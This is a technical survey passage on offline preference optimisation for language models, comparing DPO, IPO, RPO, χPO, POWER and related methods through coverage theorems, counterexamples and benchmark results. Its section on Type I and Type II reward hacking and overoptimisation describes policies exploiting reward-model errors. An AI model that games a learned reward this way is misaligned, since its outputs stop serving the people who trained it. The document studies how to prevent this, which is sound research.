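On the first prompt, the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses fall, as several researchers have also seen in real DPO training. The safe response beats the common bad one 62% of the time, yet at β = 0.05 its probability drops from 50% to 4%. The common bad response also loses probability, and nearly all of it goes to a response that no one compared.

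### When minimising a direct loss does work

Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, give conditions under which a policy with a low loss is close to a sensible target. Their analysis covers any loss applied to the gap

log(π(w | x) / μ(w | x)) − log(π(l | x) / μ(l | x)),

where μ is a base policy. With the reference policy as μ, a logistic loss gives DPO and a squared loss gives IPO. Setting μ = 1 drops the reference policy from the loss.

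Their benchmark, π⋆, is the policy whose gap minimises the expected loss for every pair of responses separately. If labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and μ is the reference policy, DPO's benchmark is exactly the optimal policy of the KL-regularised objective. The theorem needs five assumptions:

- Bounded log-probabilities: for every response, the logarithms of its probabilities under μ and under every policy in the class lie between −R/4 and R/4.
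- Realisability: the policy class contains π⋆.
- A proper loss: the best gap for a pair depends only on the pair's true win rate p. It is log(p/(1 − p)) for the logistic loss and 2p − 1 for the squared loss, up to scaling by β.
- Coverage of the benchmark: take a policy's errors in log-probability relative to π⋆, measured from their average over the data for each prompt. The mean square of these errors under π⋆ is at most C times their mean square under the data policy.
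- Curvature: moving the gaps away from their best values raises the expected loss by at least c/2 times the mean squared change.

Realisability is a strong assumption for IPO because the squared loss needs the values of 2p − 1 to add up along a chain of responses, where p is the probability that one response beats another. If a beats b 80% of the time and b beats c 80% of the time, both values are 0.6, so a would have to beat c 110% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model predicts 94%. Agarwal and colleagues accept that the squared loss corresponds to a less realistic model of preferences. The conference version of their paper adds a bound that needs only approximate realisability.

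Suppose a policy's expected loss exceeds that of π⋆ by at most Δ. The theorem states that, averaged over prompts,

KL(π⋆ ‖ π) ≤ √(Δ/c) + √(CΔ/c) + (e^R/2) · CΔ/c.

The proof has three steps.

1. Curvature turns the excess loss into an error in log-probabilities. Let e(y) be log π(y | x) − log π⋆(y | x), minus its average over the data for that prompt. The mean square of e under the data policy is at most Δ/c.

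2. Coverage carries this over to the benchmark. The mean square of e under π⋆ is at most CΔ/c.

3. Expanding the exponential gives the KL divergence. Since both policies' probabilities add up to one, the divergence for a prompt equals log E(exp(e(y))) − E(e(y)), where both averages are over π⋆. The bounds on log-probabilities keep e(y) below R, so exp(e) is at most 1 + e + e²·exp(R)/2. Using log(1 + z) ≤ z then gives the result.

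The two averages of e cancel in the last step, leaving only (e^R/2) · CΔ/c. The published bound has unnecessary square-root terms because its proof bounds those averages separately.

A small KL divergence also limits the difference in expected reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected rewards of π⋆ and π differ by at most √(KL/2), which is 0.1 when the divergence is 0.02.

### Why this does not contradict the failures

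This theorem compares the learned policy only with π⋆, not with every covered policy as the min-max guarantee does. A policy close to π⋆ can still have much lower expected reward than a covered policy. In the earlier example of two equally common responses with an 80% win rate, π⋆ at β = 1 gives the worse response 20% of the time. Always giving the better one would raise expected reward by 0.28, and that policy's density ratio is only 2. Lowering β brings π⋆ closer to that policy, but it also allows larger log-ratios and may shift π⋆ toward responses the data barely cover.

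The theorem guarantees nothing useful in the example with the safe response. At β = 1/(2 log n), the true π⋆ gives Rare A about half the time, and the coverage constant C is about n/2. The excess loss Δ typically shrinks no faster than 1/n, so CΔ does not shrink with more data. The safe response is well covered, but this doesn't help because the theorem's benchmark is π⋆.

In the three-response construction, the assumption that log-probabilities are bounded fails because the reference policy never gives c. If it gave c one time in a billion, the assumption would hold, but R would have to be at least 83, which makes e^R at least about 10^36. A bound that large allows the policy to give c almost always, even when its excess loss is tiny.

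Agarwal and colleagues offer a similar explanation for DPO's failures in practice. The logistic loss flattens as the gap grows, so its curvature falls exponentially with R, and nothing in DPO stops the gap from growing.

### Logistic and squared losses on Reddit summaries

To test this explanation, Agarwal and colleagues trained a T5 language model with 770 million parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They combined the logistic and squared losses with two base policies, the reference policy and μ = 1. They tried each loss with β values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1. The logistic loss did best at 0.1, and the squared loss did about equally well at all three, so they report its results at 0.5. They trained for 20,000 steps with 32 pairs per step, and used Gemini 1.0 Ultra to compare the summaries with those of the starting model.

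Summary quality improved at a similar rate with both losses at first and peaked at about 2,000 steps. It then collapsed with the logistic loss but stayed roughly stable with the squared loss. Log-probabilities of both preferred and rejected summaries fell in every run, but much more sharply with the logistic loss.

The estimates of R below are average gaps over the last batch of training:

| Loss | Base policy | Estimated R | Estimated curvature |
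| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic (DPO) | Reference policy | 73.2 | 0.00066 |
| Logistic | μ = 1 | 72.9 | 0.00068 |
| Squared (IPO) | Reference policy | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| Squared | μ = 1 | 4.9 | 2.0 |

At β = 0.1, a gap of 73.2 is an implicit reward gap of 7.3. DPO's policy therefore implies that the average recorded winner would win 99.9% of the time, but a single label per pair can't establish that.

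The table's curvature figures match the second derivative with respect to β times the gap, but the theorem uses curvature with respect to the gap itself, which is smaller by a factor of β². That curvature is about 0.0000066 for DPO and 0.5 for IPO, so the losses differ by a factor of about 76,000 rather than the table's 3,000.

The results are consistent with the theorem on which loss is safer, but the theorem does not predict when DPO will collapse. For DPO, R = 73.2 gives an e^R of about 10^32, so the bound is vacuous long before the end of training. For IPO, R = 4.7 gives an e^R of about 110. Both values of R are too low because they are average gaps, while the theorem's R must bound every gap.

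The choice of base policy mattered less than the choice of loss. With the squared loss, the reference policy was consistently a little better than μ = 1. With the logistic loss, μ = 1 was slightly better early on and the reference policy was better after about 5,000 steps, but by then both had collapsed.

The experiment is also small, with one task, one modest model and one automated judge, whose instructions asked for "very short and high quality summaries". The learning rate rose during the first 2,000 steps and then stayed constant, so DPO peaked just as the learning rate reached its maximum. A lower rate might have delayed the collapse. All the runs included a weak KL penalty towards the reference policy (coefficient 0.005), which did not prevent the collapse.

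## Turning the min-max problem into DPO plus a fine-tuning term

A policy can minimise DPO's loss while giving most of its probability to responses that no one compared. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) derives a remedy directly from the min-max problem. It shows that, under certain conditions, the penalised estimator reduces to DPO's loss plus a supervised fine-tuning term, which raises the probability of good recorded responses. The resulting method, regularised preference optimisation (RPO), needs no separate reward model, no sampling during training and no search for the worst reward. However, language models may not meet the conditions for this reduction.

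### From max-min to a single loss

Let L(r) be the average maximum-likelihood loss of r over the recorded pairs, so that a low L(r) means a good fit. Liu and colleagues start from the penalised form of the estimator and add a KL term. The learner looks for the policy π that maximises the minimum over r of

φ(π, r) = η · [ J_r(π) − J_r(π_base) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ] + L(r).

Here η multiplies the policy's lead instead of the fit, so a larger η means more pessimism, whereas a larger weight in Zhan and colleagues' version means less. Four steps turn the min-max problem into a loss on the recorded pairs.

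1. Swap the maximum and the minimum. The original problem finds the worst reward for each policy, then picks the policy whose worst case is best. The swapped problem finds the best policy for each reward, then picks the reward whose best policy scores lowest.

2. Solve for the policy. With r fixed, the best policy is π_r, the KL-regularised optimum from the DPO derivation, and its regularised value is β · E(log Z(x)). The problem is now to minimise over r

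   η · [ β · E(log Z(x)) − J_r(π_base) ] + L(r).

3. Replace the reward. Substitute r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x). The two log Z(x) terms in the bracket cancel, which leaves −β · E_base(log π_r(y | x)) plus a constant, where E_base is the average over baseline responses. The same substitution turns L(r) into the DPO loss.

4. Train the policy directly. With the trainable policy π in place of π_r, the loss to minimise is

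   L_DPO(π) − ηβ · E_base(log π(y | x)).

The second term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on responses from the baseline policy. Liu and colleagues use the distribution of recorded winners as the baseline. DPO already computes the winners' log-probabilities, so the extra term adds almost no computation. The data also cover this baseline well. Each winner is one of two draws from the data policy, so no response is more than twice as likely under the baseline as under the data policy.

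The fine-tuning term corrects a failure that Song and colleagues found in DPO, which determines only the ratio of a's probability to b's and leaves the unseen response c free to have any share of the total. With the data policy as the baseline, the term favors probability on a and b, so c has zero probability at the minimum. The term also slightly weakens the preference for a. At β = 0.1 and η = 0.005, a's implied win rate falls from 80% to 79.75%.

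Liu and colleagues explain the effect through the gradient. For each pair, DPO raises the winner's log-probability and lowers the loser's with equal weight, and β can change only the size of that weight. The supervised term raises only the winner's log-probability, so it changes the direction of the update. Its weight is small at first, and with η = 0.005 it equals DPO's weight only once the winner has a 99.5% chance of being preferred under the implicit reward.

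### When the swap is valid

A policy chosen after seeing the reward does at least as well as one chosen before, so the swap can only raise the value of the problem or leave it unchanged. Liu and colleagues use a 1953 theorem by Ky Fan to show that it leaves the value unchanged under two conditions on the reward class. The class must be compact, and φ must be "convex-like". This means that for any rewards r₁ and r₂ and any α between 0 and 1, the class contains an r₃ with

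φ(π, r₃) ≤ α · φ(π, r₁) + (1 − α) · φ(π, r₂) for every policy π.

A reward class meets the second condition if it is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. The average can then serve as r₃, because J_r is linear in r and L is convex. Linear rewards with bounded weights form such a class. The policy class also has to include every policy that only gives responses that π_ref can also give.

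The learner needs the right policy, and equal values alone do not guarantee it. In the earlier two-model example, action x is worth 1 or 0.49 and action y is worth 0 or 0.51. A mixture with about 2% weight on the first model makes both actions worth 0.5. Every policy is optimal for that mixture, but only an even split between x and y has the best worst-case value. The KL term removes this ambiguity by giving each reward a unique best policy.

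The swap also changes the kind of pessimism, from policy-centric to value-centric. Fan's conditions, together with the KL term, make the two kinds agree.

### The guarantee

The main theorem of Liu and colleagues concerns the max-min problem before the swap, and it does not need convexity. It assumes that the reward class contains the true reward and that all rewards lie between 0 and R. Set β = 1/√n and η = √(24 · log(N/δ)/n) / (1 + e^R)². Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the suboptimality relative to a comparator π is at most

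[ √6 · (1 + e^R)² · (T² + 1) · √(log(N/δ)) + 4 · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ] / (4√n).

N is the number of reward functions needed to approximate the class to within 1/(6(1 + e^R)n). T is the error-transfer ratio, which is the coverage coefficient from Zhan and colleagues' theorem. The data therefore need to cover only the comparator and the baseline. T appears squared because η is fixed in advance. A corollary extends the guarantee to the policy from the swapped problem whenever the swap is valid.

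For R = 1, log(N/δ) = 20 and T² = 1.5, the bound without the KL term is 0.95 for 10,000 comparisons and 0.095 for a million. This value of T² is the largest that a density ratio of 4 allows when the baseline is the data policy. The factor (1 + e^R)² is larger than necessary because the proof uses a loose lower bound on the sigmoid's slope. Using the exact slope would replace this factor with κ from the finite-class bound, reducing it from about 3,090 to 57 at R = 4.

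The limit R has no counterpart in the loss. Liu and colleagues illustrate RPO with a single record in which a beats b. DPO's loss then allows any split between a and an unseen response c, whereas RPO's minimum always gives a. In their example a is the best response. But if b's reward were higher by 1, a would still win 27% of their comparisons, and after such a win RPO's minimum would still always give a.

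Another corollary says that if no prompt is more than C′ times as common in use as in training, the shortfall against the policy that is optimal for every prompt grows by a factor of at most C′. Liu and colleagues plot 1,536-dimensional embeddings of the prompts in two dimensions to argue that their benchmarks meet this condition. Overlap in the plot is weak evidence, because prompts that overlap in two dimensions can still differ in the full embedding space.

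### The counterexample without convexity

Huang and colleagues show that the first step of the derivation fails when the reward class is not convex. They use the example with one safe response, in which the true reward gives 1 to Rare A and 0 to Rare B, and the rival reward reverses these values. Both rewards fit the data equally well if neither rare response appears in it.

Before the swap, the learner must find a policy that does well under both rewards. With 1,000 comparisons and β = 0.05, the max-min policy gives the safe response 99.8% of the time, and its true reward is only about 0.00002 below that of always giving it. After the swap, the learner must choose one of the two rewards, and nothing favours the true one. If it picks the rival, it gives Rare B 96% of the time and falls short by 0.48, exactly as DPO does.

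The supervised term cannot break the tie. The best policies for the two rewards give the safe response the same probability, and they also match on the common bad response. They differ only in that the probabilities of Rare A and Rare B are swapped, and these two responses are equally common under the data policy. The average log-probability of baseline responses is therefore the same for both policies, whatever the value of η. This also holds when the recorded winners are the baseline, because no winner is a rare response.

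Adding the average of the two rewards to the class would remove the problem. The average gives both rare responses 0.5, so they offer no gain over the safe one. The best regularised value for the average is 0.465, compared with 0.622 for either original reward, so the swapped problem selects the average. The optimal policy for the average is the one that gives the safe response 99.8% of the time.

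With a second prompt added, Huang and colleagues' result covers every β and every η ≥ 0. With probability at least 6%, the learner falls short of a policy whose density ratio is at most 2, by at least 1/16 when β is at most 1/(2 log n) and by at least log(2)/(16 log n) when β is larger. Their own method, χPO, has a shortfall of order 1/√n on the same problem. The proof assumes that the learner breaks ties the wrong way, so one that broke them at random would fail half as often.

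This is consistent with the theorems of Liu and colleagues, who state the convexity condition and prove their main bound without it. A class of two rewards is compact but not convex-like, so their corollary for the combined loss does not apply. The disagreement is about whether language models satisfy the condition. Averaging two rewards corresponds to a policy proportional to √(π₁π₂), the geometric mean of two policies over whole responses. A network that generates one token at a time may be unable to represent that policy, even if it can represent π₁ and π₂. Huang and colleagues therefore call the condition unrealistic. A large network might still come close enough to convexity for the failure to be rare, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

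### Reversing the sign

*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) uses one construction for both offline and online learning. It fits the reward by maximum likelihood, with an extra term for the value that a policy could achieve under that reward. In offline learning, the term penalises rewards under which a policy could achieve a high value, as in step 2 above. The sign is reversed for online learning, so the term favours these rewards. The policy then tries responses that might be excellent, and new human judgments correct it if they are not. In the combined loss, the reversed sign moves probability away from baseline responses instead of towards them.

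Cen and colleagues prove guarantees for both settings, with the same rates as standard reinforcement learning. According to Huang and colleagues, the offline analysis covers linear rewards, which provide the convexity needed to swap the maximum and minimum. They are surprised by the contrast with 2024 work on online learning, which proves a guarantee for the optimistic version with general policy classes and no convexity condition. The difference arises because an optimistic learner maximises over both rewards and policies, which can be done in either order, and only a pessimistic learner has to swap a maximum with a minimum.

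### How RPO performed

Liu and colleagues trained a fine-tuned Mistral model on UltraFeedback, a dataset with about 60,000 prompts, and a fine-tuned Gemma model on a mixture of about 7,000 comparisons. Each model has about 7 billion parameters. They report η = 0.005 for both. (Their table of settings lists 0.01 and 0.05 under η, but these are probably values of β.) GPT-4 models judged the answers in all three tests below.

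| Test | Mistral, RPO | Mistral, DPO | Gemma, RPO | Gemma, DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct comparison on 150 held-out prompts | 56.0% | 44.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| MT-Bench, 160 questions scored from 1 to 10 | 7.38 | 7.28 | 7.92 | 7.69 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 | 23.28% | 21.15% | 15.51% | 15.36% |

RPO did better each time, but mostly by small margins. With 150 prompts, the standard error of a win rate is about 4 percentage points, so neither direct comparison clearly shows which method is better. The training settings list only one random seed.

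On school mathematics problems (GSM8K), the Gemma model scored 49.9% with a variant of RPO that divides the supervised term by response length, compared with 45.3% with DPO. The two methods tied on one standard coding test, and DPO scored 0.2 points higher on the harder science questions.

Liu and colleagues also found that RPO kept the log-probabilities of the preferred answers in the data well above DPO's. They take this as evidence of less overoptimisation, but the added term directly increases those log-probabilities, so they would probably rise even if the model's answers got no better. The experiments measure average quality. A test of the guarantee would vary how well the data cover a known good policy and check whether the learned policy performs about as well as that policy.

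### Distilling a family of reward models

Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, bring back an explicit reward model but keep the supervised training. They score the responses once with a fitted reward r̂, then train the policy so that its implicit reward gaps match those of r̂. For two responses y₁ and y₂, the loss is

[ r̂(x, y₁) − r̂(x, y₂) − β log(π(y₁ | x)/π_ref(y₁ | x)) + β log(π(y₂ | x)/π_ref(y₂ | x)) ]².

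The pairs need no human labels because r̂ supplies the target. If the pairs are diverse enough, minimising this loss gives the same policy as optimising the KL-regularised objective for r̂. The target is also finite, so the loss does not push the policy's log-ratios to grow without limit, whereas DPO can.

Fisch and colleagues show how badly DPO can behave when each response appears in only one pair and has its own parameter. A policy then minimises the loss if it gives the losing responses zero probability and the winning responses any positive probability, however small, even if all the remaining probability goes to responses outside the data. Changing β affects how fast training approaches such a policy, but not which policies minimise the loss.

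They also analyse a toy model in which a text's probability depends only on how often each word appears. Suppose the winner is "great film great", the loser is "great film dull", and the vocabulary contains only these three words. DPO raises the weight of "great" and lowers that of "dull". The winner's probability at first rises from 3.7%, then falls towards zero as "great great great" takes up nearly all the probability.

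Because a single reward model can be wrong, Fisch and colleagues also maximise the policy's worst-case improvement across a family of reward models that fit the data reasonably well. They show that this amounts to adding a KL term to the distillation loss. RPO's supervised term is closely related. With π_ref as the baseline, it equals KL(π_ref ‖ π) up to a constant. This KL becomes infinite if the policy assigns zero probability to any response that π_ref can produce. Huang and colleagues also raise their convexity objection against this approach.

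Fisch and colleagues report that distillation performs about as well as existing direct methods on unbiased preference data. It does significantly better than DPO and IPO when the data is biased, particularly in its pessimistic form. These experiments test robustness to a shift in the annotations, so they fit the purpose of a worst-case method better than a general benchmark does. They do not test how the error depends on coverage.

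### POWER and two types of reward hacking

The methods above still measure the policy against π_ref, which may differ from the policy that produced the data. Rashidinejad and Tian distinguish two failures that can result. In Type I reward hacking, a bad response that is rare in the data wins its comparisons by chance, and the learner adopts it. In Type II, a good response to which the initial model already gives high probability is rare in the data and loses its comparisons by chance, so training makes the model worse.

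They prove that DPO plus fine-tuning suffers from Type II for every η ≥ 0. Their example has three responses, and the initial model is already the best policy in the class. With three or more comparisons, training lowers the model's expected reward by more than 0.1 with a probability of at least about 10%. The supervised term cannot help if it imitates recorded winners, because the good response lost. Imitating the initial model would help preserve that response, but the data cover that model poorly. This poor coverage also explains why the result is consistent with RPO's guarantee, since the comparator here is the initial model.

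Rashidinejad and Tian's method against Type I, POWER, combines a worst-case reward with a weighted entropy, −E_π(ω(y) · log π(y | x)), where ω(y) is a weight for each response. This replaces the KL penalty. For a fixed reward, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

r(x, y) = β · ω(y) · (log π(y | x) + 1) + a constant for the prompt.

The reference policy no longer appears, so the learner can move far from the initial model when the data support it. The weights can also correct for length. Suppose two responses of 200 and 50 tokens both have an average log-probability of −1 per token. Their total log-probabilities differ by 150, but with ω equal to one over the length, their implicit rewards differ by only 0.015β.

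Rashidinejad and Tian reduce the worst-case max-min problem to a single loss and prove that POWER competes with the best policy the data cover. This reduction again requires exchanging the maximum and the minimum, which raises the same question of convexity.

They update the preference labels during training to counter Type II. With a label ℓ between 0 and 1, the gradient of the logistic loss is proportional to ℓ − σ(gap), where the gap is the difference in implicit rewards. The gradient therefore shrinks towards zero as a label moves towards the policy's prediction, σ(gap). The updates move the labels of unreliable records in this direction, which keeps the policy closer to the initial model on those responses.

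The combined method, POWER-DL, beat DPO by up to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and up to 11.5 points on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. It maintained or improved GSM8K scores, while DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference policy, sometimes reduced them sharply. The margins over DPO are much larger than RPO's, but they are the best results across several settings. They also measure average quality, and the gains could come from the length weighting or the label updates instead of the pessimism.

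### Penalising each response separately

Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, avoid the problem with swapping the maximum and minimum by choosing a simpler plausible set. They let each response's reward vary independently within k(x, y) of its estimate. The reward r̂ − k is then the worst case for every policy, so their order does not matter. The solution is the ordinary KL-regularised policy multiplied by exp(−k(x, y)/β) and renormalised, so a developer can adjust a trained DPO model without retraining it.

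Suppose the reference policy gives a and c equally often in the earlier example, where the estimated rewards are 0.2 ± 0.05 for a and 0.5 ± 0.6 for c. At β = 0.1, the ordinary policy favours c by 20 to 1. The penalties reduce the rewards to 0.15 for a and −0.1 for c, so the adjusted policy favours a by 12 to 1.

Ahmed and colleagues set k by treating the responses to a prompt as a network whose links are weighted by how often people compared each pair. Responses with few or only indirect links to the others get a larger penalty. They prove that the resulting intervals contain the true rewards with high probability if the network is connected. The penalty also grows roughly as the square root of the number of possible responses. The construction is therefore unsuitable for language models, where the possible responses are practically unlimited and a prompt often has only one recorded pair.

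Their first experiment uses a gridworld, a small simulated environment, with safe and risky actions and very uneven numbers of comparisons. The robust method had an average return of 0.609, compared with 0.570 for DPO, and 73% fewer constraint violations. Of these experiments, this one tests pessimism most directly, because the authors controlled which actions the data covered.

For a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, Ahmed and colleagues replaced k with a score for how ambiguous each prompt is. Accuracy at predicting human preferences stayed at 58%, with a confidence interval from 48% to 68% at the strongest setting. The average log-probability gap between preferred and rejected responses rose from 21.97 to 23.05. They count this increase as an improvement, although in the gridworld they describe smaller gaps as the sign of pessimism.

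## Replacing the inner minimum with a chi-squared penalty or an ensemble

RPO avoids searching for the worst-case reward by swapping the maximum and the minimum, but the swap can fail if the reward class is not convex. Another approach keeps the original order and works out the minimum in advance. For some plausible sets, a policy's worst-case value has a simple formula, which the learner can use as a penalty.

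### A formula for the worst case

Suppose the plausible set contains every reward function whose root-mean-square distance from the fitted reward r̂, averaged over the data policy, is at most ε. Write ρ(y) for the density ratio π(y | x)/π_data(y | x) and C for its average over responses from π, the coefficient C_avg from before. The lowest expected reward of π over this set is

E_π(r̂) − ε · √C.

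The Cauchy-Schwarz step of the min-max proof shows that no reward in the set can lower the policy's value by more than ε · √C, and the reward r̂ − ε · ρ/√C lowers it by exactly that much. The worst reward therefore reduces each response's estimated reward in proportion to its density ratio.

If ε instead limits the root-mean-square error in reward gaps, and the score is the lead over the data policy, the deduction becomes ε · √((C − 1)/2), as before. The quantity under the root is the chi-squared divergence, as Huang and colleagues define it:

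D_χ²(π ‖ π_data) = ½ · E_data((ρ − 1)²) = (C − 1)/2.

A penalty on D_χ² itself is easier to use than one on its square root. For any β > 0,

ε · √D_χ² ≤ β · D_χ² + ε²/(4β).

Subtracting β · D_χ² from a policy's fitted lead therefore gives a score that exceeds its worst-case lead by at most ε²/(4β), for any policy. The penalty also comes exactly from an inner minimum over all reward functions, where the objective adds 1/(4β) times each function's mean squared distance from r̂ in reward gaps. This is the penalised form of the min-max estimator, with squared distance in place of the likelihood.

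In the earlier example with short, long and odd answers, the faulty fit gives the odd answer a reward of 2, and ε is about 0.2. Always giving the odd answer has a fitted lead of 1.29 over the data policy, but D_χ² is 99.5, so the deduction is 1.99 and the worst-case lead is −0.70, which is also its true lead. Always giving the short answer ranks higher, with a fitted lead of 0.29, a deduction of 0.17 and a worst-case lead of 0.12.

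A KL penalty can also put the short answer first, but only if β is above 0.23, which penalizes the short answer by 0.21. With the chi-squared penalty, β only has to be just above 0.01, which penalizes the short answer by less than 0.01.

The simple formula comes from allowing every reward function near r̂, including functions outside the reward class, so structure in the class cannot reduce the penalty. In the earlier example with a million correct phrasings, the penalty on always giving the same one is very large even if people care only about correctness. Huang and colleagues say their techniques appear unable to give guarantees based on finer coverage coefficients.

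### Deriving χPO

Huang and colleagues turn this penalty into χ²-preference optimisation (χPO), a loss on recorded pairs. They assume that the reference policy π_ref produced the data, so ρ is also the ratio to π_ref.

The derivation follows DPO's. For a penalty of the form E_ref(f(ρ)), the best policy for a reward r normally satisfies

r(x, y) = β · f′(ρ(y)) + a constant for the prompt.

The constant cancels within a pair, leaving a loss that involves only the policy. For the KL penalty, f(z) = z log z, and the result is DPO.

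The substitution fails with the chi-squared penalty alone, because the best policy can give some responses zero probability. With the faulty fit and β = 0.05, the best policy gives the short answer 89% of the time and the odd one 11% of the time, and never gives the long one. Any reward for the long answer below 0.89 leads to the same policy, so the reward cannot be recovered from the policy.

Adding a KL term solves the problem. Its slope falls to minus infinity as a probability approaches zero, so every response keeps some probability. The mixed penalty is β · D_χ² + β · KL, with f(z) = ½(z − 1)² + z log z. Its derivative is the link function

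φ(z) = z + log z.

The χPO loss, averaged over the data, is

−log σ( clip[ β · φ(π(w | x)/π_ref(w | x)) − β · φ(π(l | x)/π_ref(l | x)) ] ).

χPO replaces log z in DPO with φ(z), which is a one-line code change apart from the clipping. The KL term can be much weaker than the chi-squared term. Huang and colleagues prove the same guarantee for z + γ log z with any γ in (0, 1].

The clip limits the difference to between −2R and 2R, where rewards lie between 0 and R. This prevents a huge density ratio from dominating the loss, and it does not exclude the target policy, whose implicit reward gaps equal the true ones. Once a pair's difference passes the limit, its gradient is zero and the pair no longer affects the policy update.

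The extra z term matters when a policy raises a response's probability. Increasing a density ratio from 1 to 10 adds 2.3β to DPO's implicit reward and 11.3β to χPO's, so χPO can represent a given reward gap with a much smaller change in probability. When ratios are far below 1, z is negligible and the two losses nearly coincide. χPO's loss therefore adds little protection on pairs where both responses' probabilities have fallen well below their reference values, as often happens in DPO training.

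### The theorem and the choice of β

Let M be the number of policies in the class and V a limit on the implicit reward gap between any two responses under any of these policies. Let ε now stand for V · e^(2R) · √(log(M/δ)/n). Theorem 3.1 of Huang and colleagues assumes that the class contains the best policy under the mixed penalty for the true reward. With probability at least 1 − δ, every comparator π then satisfies, up to a constant factor,

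J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ ε · √C + β · C + ε²/β,

where C is the comparator's average density ratio.

The proof rests on a property of the implicit reward. Any policy is the best one under the mixed penalty for its own implicit reward, β · φ(ρ). The χPO policy therefore maximises a penalised objective, although no separate reward model exists, and maximum likelihood makes its implicit reward accurate on the data. Each of the three terms has its own source:

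- ε · √C is the error in valuing the comparator, as in the min-max proof.
- β · C is the penalty on the comparator, which biases the learner against policies that differ from the data policy.
- ε²/β is what remains of the error in valuing the learned policy. If the learned policy's average ratio is Ĉ, the error is about ε · √Ĉ, but the penalty subtracts about β · Ĉ. The difference is at most ε²/(4β), however large Ĉ is.

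A KL penalty grows too slowly to cancel the error in the third term.

The best β for a given comparator is ε/√C. All three terms then equal ε · √C, which matches the min-max guarantee's dependence on C and n, but this choice requires knowing C. Setting β = ε works for every comparator, with a bound of ε · (√C + C + 1). This bound is 7ε instead of 6ε for C = 4, and 111ε instead of 30ε for C = 100. In general, the number of comparisons needed grows with C² instead of C. Huang and colleagues show that, for a policy class built from a reward class, some β achieves the better rate against all comparators at once, but they know of no way to find it from the data. The constrained min-max estimator achieves that rate without knowing C.

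The theorem also relies heavily on V. Suppose the reference policy gives a response c one time in a billion and a learned policy gives it half the time. With β = 0.1, the implicit reward of c is 2 under DPO's link, an ordinary value, but about 50 million under φ. A class that contains this learned policy therefore has a huge V, which makes the bound useless. If c never appears in a recorded pair, the χPO loss does not rule the policy out, because the clip acts only on recorded pairs, so the limit on V has to exclude it.

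Huang and colleagues respond that V need not weaken the guarantee in principle, because one could first remove every policy whose implicit reward gaps exceed 2R. They acknowledge that this may be difficult in practice. For a neural network, it would mean checking responses outside the data. They also describe a two-stage method, with a guarantee that does not depend on V, that fits a reward and then optimises it under a chi-squared penalty. The second stage has to sample from the policy during training, as PPO does.

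### How far each penalty lets the policy move

If rewards lie between 0 and R, the best policy under the mixed penalty has a density ratio of at most about 1 + R/β. Under a KL penalty alone, the limit is exp(R/β).

| β, with R = 1 | Limit under the mixed penalty | Limit under KL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 11 | 22,026 |
| 0.05 | 21 | 485 million |
| 0.01 | 101 | 2.7 × 10^43 |

Halving β roughly doubles the first limit and squares the second. A developer can therefore make β small enough for the policy to follow well-supported rewards without rare responses dominating its output.

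The three-response example shows the effect. For each penalty, the table gives the true reward of the best policy for the faulty fit. The data policy earns 0.70.

| β | KL penalty | Mixed penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.91 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

With the best β for each, the KL penalty reaches about 0.78 and the mixed penalty about 0.92. The min-max learner reached 0.995 on this example, partly because its plausible set contained only two rewards. In the example with one safe response, χPO falls short by about 0.003, while DPO at β = 0.05 falls short by 0.48 after picking the wrong reward.

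The reversed KL divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), which *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* analyses, puts no fixed limit on the ratio π/π_ref. For example, if one response has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, the best policy at β = 0.1 gives that response more than 90% of the time, however rare it is under π_ref.

*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) applies the mixed penalty to data in which responses also have ratings, and describes KL as strictly suboptimal in the worst case. The difference is small if the policy class contains only policies close to the reference policy, because when all ratios ρ are near 1, both divergences are close to half the average of (ρ − 1)².

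### χPO on Reddit summaries

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on the Reddit summarisation data, starting from a fine-tuned Pythia model with one billion parameters. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline. The table shows win rates at the end of training, with standard errors over three random seeds.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3% | 55.8 ± 2.1% |
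| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6% | 50.3 ± 0.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6% | 38.0 ± 0.7% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6% | 14.7 ± 3.9% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3% | 3.4 ± 1.5% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8% | 0.5 ± 0.2% |

The two methods are indistinguishable in the first row, which is a standard setup for DPO, but χPO is more robust to bad settings. At β = 0.005, DPO's win rate collapses while χPO's stays above 50%. In the two-epoch runs, DPO peaks after about half an epoch and then declines, while χPO improves and levels off. However, χPO's win rate at β = 0.05 still falls by eight points between the second and fourth epochs.

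χPO also stayed much closer to the reference policy in KL divergence at the same β. This is partly by construction, because the mixed penalty adds a chi-squared term to the KL term that DPO already has. A comparison at equal divergence would show more clearly whether χPO uses the data better or just moves less.

### When the data policy is unknown

The discussion of χPO so far assumes that the reference policy produced the recorded responses, which is often untrue of public datasets. In UltraFeedback, for example, the responses come from a pool of models that includes GPT-4, whose probabilities developers cannot obtain. Developers can still compute a chi-squared penalty relative to their own starting model, but that penalty does not measure how well the data cover a response.

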